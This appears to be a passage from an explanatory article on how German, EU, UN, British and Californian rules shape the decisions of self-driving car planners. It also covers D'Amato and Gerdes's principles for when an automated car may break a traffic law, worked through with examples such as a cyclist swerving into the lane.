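The bill also requires the car to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and to refuse it if it would endanger someone. In Austin, a Waymo car drove past a school bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. A second check by the car might have prevented that, but it would have depended on the same perception that led the car to ask the worker.

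Another clause in the Bundestag bill requires the car to enter the minimal-risk state when it loses its secure radio link. If a city's mobile network failed, a whole fleet would stop at once, which could cause the kind of obstruction seen in San Francisco during its power cut.

### What a German manufacturer has to show

A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), governs approval. As amended in May 2026, it requires a car to detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict their movements, weigh the risks and carry out a suitable manoeuvre. It sets one number for the prediction, an assumed maximum braking rate of 10 m/s² for moving vehicles.

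Mobileye wanted regulators to set values of this kind. In the earlier RSS example at 50 km/h, raising the front car's assumed braking from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the required gap from 24.9 m to 27.3 m. If the Porsche ahead braked at 12.57 m/s², the car behind could still hit it, but at about 14 km/h instead of 21 km/h. An engineer can copy the number because the law has already settled how cautious to be about how hard other cars might brake, whereas the instruction to weigh risks provides no such number.

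As evidence, the manufacturer must submit a safety concept, a catalogue of test scenarios, and proof that the car can handle conditions that tests can't reproduce. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority can also demand access to software and algorithms. Its inspectors could read a planner's written rules, but they would have to judge a learned planner mostly by its test results.

The manufacturer also needs approval before it uses any later change to the car. Under this rule, Waymo would have needed approval for the August 2025 release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. The authority might have caught the fault, but only if someone had thought to test a car that was waiting for a bus and appeared to be in its way.

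Local authorities must separately approve the area where the cars will drive. Under the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the cars may not endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. A company could use crash statistics to argue that its learned planner meets this standard, if it has driven enough on comparable roads.

### One death in ten million hours

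The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it bans weighing people by personal characteristics, much as German law does, and also bars a car from putting the lives of its occupants above those of people outside. The selfish planner from the Munich simulations, which accounted for only its occupants' risk, would break the second rule.

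The regulation also suggests an acceptable rate of one death per ten million hours of driving, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. This is a tenth of the rate Mobileye gives for human drivers. A regulator can use the rate to judge a fleet, but it doesn't determine what a planner should do at a particular kerb.

A company would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target, because a fleet that only just met the target would have about a 5% chance of driving that long without one ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's 200 million miles come to only 10 million hours. A new manufacturer has no such record, so regulators have to rely mainly on simulations, track tests and audits before its cars carry the public.

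### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and must use simulation, track testing and real-world trials to show that the cars obey traffic rules.

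An engineer can't code "no unreasonable risk", so the rules place requirements on the manufacturer's safety evidence. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists audited safety processes, credible testing, monitoring of cars in service and a system for storing driving data. These requirements suit learned planners fairly well, because none of them requires a readable rule behind each decision. But a manufacturer chooses much of the evidence itself, so a regulator has to look for dangerous scenes that the manufacturer left out.

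If the UN's timetable holds, the rules were not yet in force in early October 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the responsible UN official as expecting them to take effect in January 2027. WAM reports that they would take effect only about a month after adoption, but January is more plausible because the agreement that covers most of the participating countries normally allows six months for objections.

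Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the first, from 1958, a manufacturer can sell a car in any participating country once one of them has approved it. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, from 1998, which does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals, so adopting the rules does not by itself allow cars approved elsewhere to be sold there. China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

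### Careful and competent in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a car that can drive itself "safely and legally". Under the act's loose definitions, a car drives safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The government must publish a statement of safety principles that aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government called for evidence on the statement in 2025 and planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

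British courts already use a similar phrase to judge whether a particular piece of driving, such as how someone approached a crossing, was dangerous. A regulator could assess a self-driving car in the same way, or compare its crash rate with that of careful drivers. A learned planner might do well on crash rate but badly when particular pieces of its driving are judged, because a rare but glaring mistake hardly changes an average.

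The definition of "legally" allows for a car occasionally breaking a rule by mistake. This makes it possible to authorise a learned planner, which can't guarantee perfect compliance. But the act doesn't specify what risk is acceptable, and a failure rate of one in a thousand might be tolerable for failing to indicate but not for passing a stopped school bus.

### Notices for driverless cars in California

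California police used to have no way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because the ticket had to go to a driver. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notice itself carries no fine.

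The notices enforce ordinary traffic law, so engineers can code its explicit rules but have to interpret the rest. They apply equally to hand-written and learned planners, since the officer needs to know only what the car did. They also give the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the company. But officers see only a small share of a fleet's driving, so a low number of notices is weak evidence that the cars obey the law.

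The same law lets emergency officials send a company the boundary of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This rule is much easier to code than "do not obstruct firefighters" because the trigger arrives as data, so the car doesn't have to recognise it through its cameras.

### Exceptional driving principles

D'Amato and colleagues argue that developers in the United States don't need new laws to know when a car may break a traffic rule. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that the project began with a policy at Ford, where his collaborators work, of always following the law. The researchers wanted to know whether this policy should apply to automated driving, and whether it is ever ethical for a car to break a traffic law. They propose four principles:

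- **Duty of care (0):** The car owes care to each road user and may not neglect one to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Avoiding harm (1):** The car may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no legal manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would cause greater harm, and the manoeuvre doesn't breach the duty of care to anyone else.
- **Explicit rules (2A):** Otherwise, the car obeys every explicit rule.
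- **Rules that need interpretation (2B):** Where the law uses words such as "practicable", the car may choose the interpretation that helps traffic move, if the risk is reasonable.

Principle 1 is based on the necessity defence, which excuses breaking a law to prevent a greater harm. Florida's version requires a real and imminent danger and no reasonable alternative. Court decisions can also clarify what traffic rules mean. In *Leming v. Texas*, a court found that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. A Florida court, by contrast, applied a 12-inch limit on parking distance from the kerb literally. An engineer can program the 12-inch limit as written but has to interpret how far "to some degree" lets a car leave its lane.

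To put the principles into a planner, D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the car. The outermost keeps the ride comfortable, the middle one marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks a collision. The car may break a traffic rule only if it predicts that something will cross the innermost boundary. Its planned trajectory must also end with the car driving legally again or in a safe state.

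### When a cyclist swerves into the lane

Gerdes' example of a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist shows how narrow the exception is. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a cyclist ahead, riding at 5 m/s, swerves into the middle of the car's lane. The car responds after 0.3 seconds and can brake at 8 m/s².

The car closes 4.5 m on the cyclist before it responds and another 14.1 m while slowing to the cyclist's speed, so it needs 18.6 m to avoid a collision by braking. If it steers with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², it can move 1.5 m to the left within 15.1 m. That is enough to get past the cyclist, but it takes it over the line.

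| Situation | What the principles require |
|---|---|
| The cyclist rides steadily ahead of the car | Follow, unless local law allows crossing the line to overtake |
| The cyclist comes too close, but the car predicts no collision | Restore the gap and stay in the lane |
| The cyclist swerves in 25 m ahead | Brake in the lane |
| The cyclist swerves in 16 m ahead, and the oncoming lane is clear | Cross the line, then return |
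| The cyclist swerves in 16 m ahead, and a vehicle is close in the oncoming lane | Brake as hard as possible in the lane |

In the last case, the car is travelling about 23 km/h faster when it hits the cyclist. Gerdes defends this by arguing that the driver in the other lane has done nothing wrong and should not be drawn into the crash.

The hard part is deciding what counts as close. Suppose the oncoming vehicle is 160 m away, the two vehicles approach each other at a combined 40 m/s, and the car needs three seconds to swerve and return. They would meet after four seconds, so the car has time. If the engineer has set the duty-of-care boundary too wide, the planner will reject this manoeuvre and hit the cyclist unnecessarily. D'Amato and colleagues warn about this problem and note that RSS following distances are considerably larger than the law requires. They don't say how large the boundary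 should be, so an engineer can code the order of the principles but still has to choose the distances.

A learned planner could propose the swerve, and a checker with explicit rules could determine whether the exception applies. A regulator could then test cases on both sides of the threshold to confirm that the car crosses the line when it has to and stays in its lane when braking is enough. Both results depend on predicting the collision correctly, and a false alarm would send the car over the line unnecessarily.

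### Should cars break minor rules as people do?

Gerdes describes "naturalistic driving" as the view that a self-driving car should speed if the people around it are speeding. The main argument for it is that other drivers expect normal behaviour. They are more likely to tailgate and overtake a car that keeps to 50 mph when everyone else is doing 55. Supporters can also argue that police tolerate small excesses, so the limit drivers actually follow is higher than the posted one. Gerdes and Thornton made similar points in 2016, when they proposed treating traffic law as a cost.

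Driving at 55 mph instead of 50 saves passengers only 65 seconds over ten miles and gives the car 21% more kinetic energy in a crash. Matching the speed of surrounding traffic could have a larger safety benefit, but that depends on the road, and showing that it outweighs the harm from higher speeds would require crash data.

In his interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes objects that no law allows drivers to speed because others do. He also sees obedience to traffic law as the main way for people to hold these cars accountable. A company that programs thousands of cars to speed has in effect changed the limit without asking anyone, whereas a human driver who speeds makes a personal choice and risks a ticket.

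D'Amato and colleagues recommend asking regulators to change a bad rule. This can be slow, but it lets the public see the argument and respond. It is the better approach for explicit rules because legislators can grant exceptions openly, as Pennsylvania did when it let drivers cross the centre line to pass a cyclist. Britain's standard also leaves little room for naturalistic driving, because it tolerates only a low risk of infractions and a car designed to speed with the traffic would commit them routinely.

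The naturalistic view is more convincing where the law depends on what is reasonable. For example, after a full stop at a four-way junction, a car may have to edge forward to show that it intends to go, and recordings of human drivers are a good guide to how far and how fast it should move. But a planner trained on those recordings will also learn illegal driving from them unless the developer filters it out or enforces the explicit rules separately.
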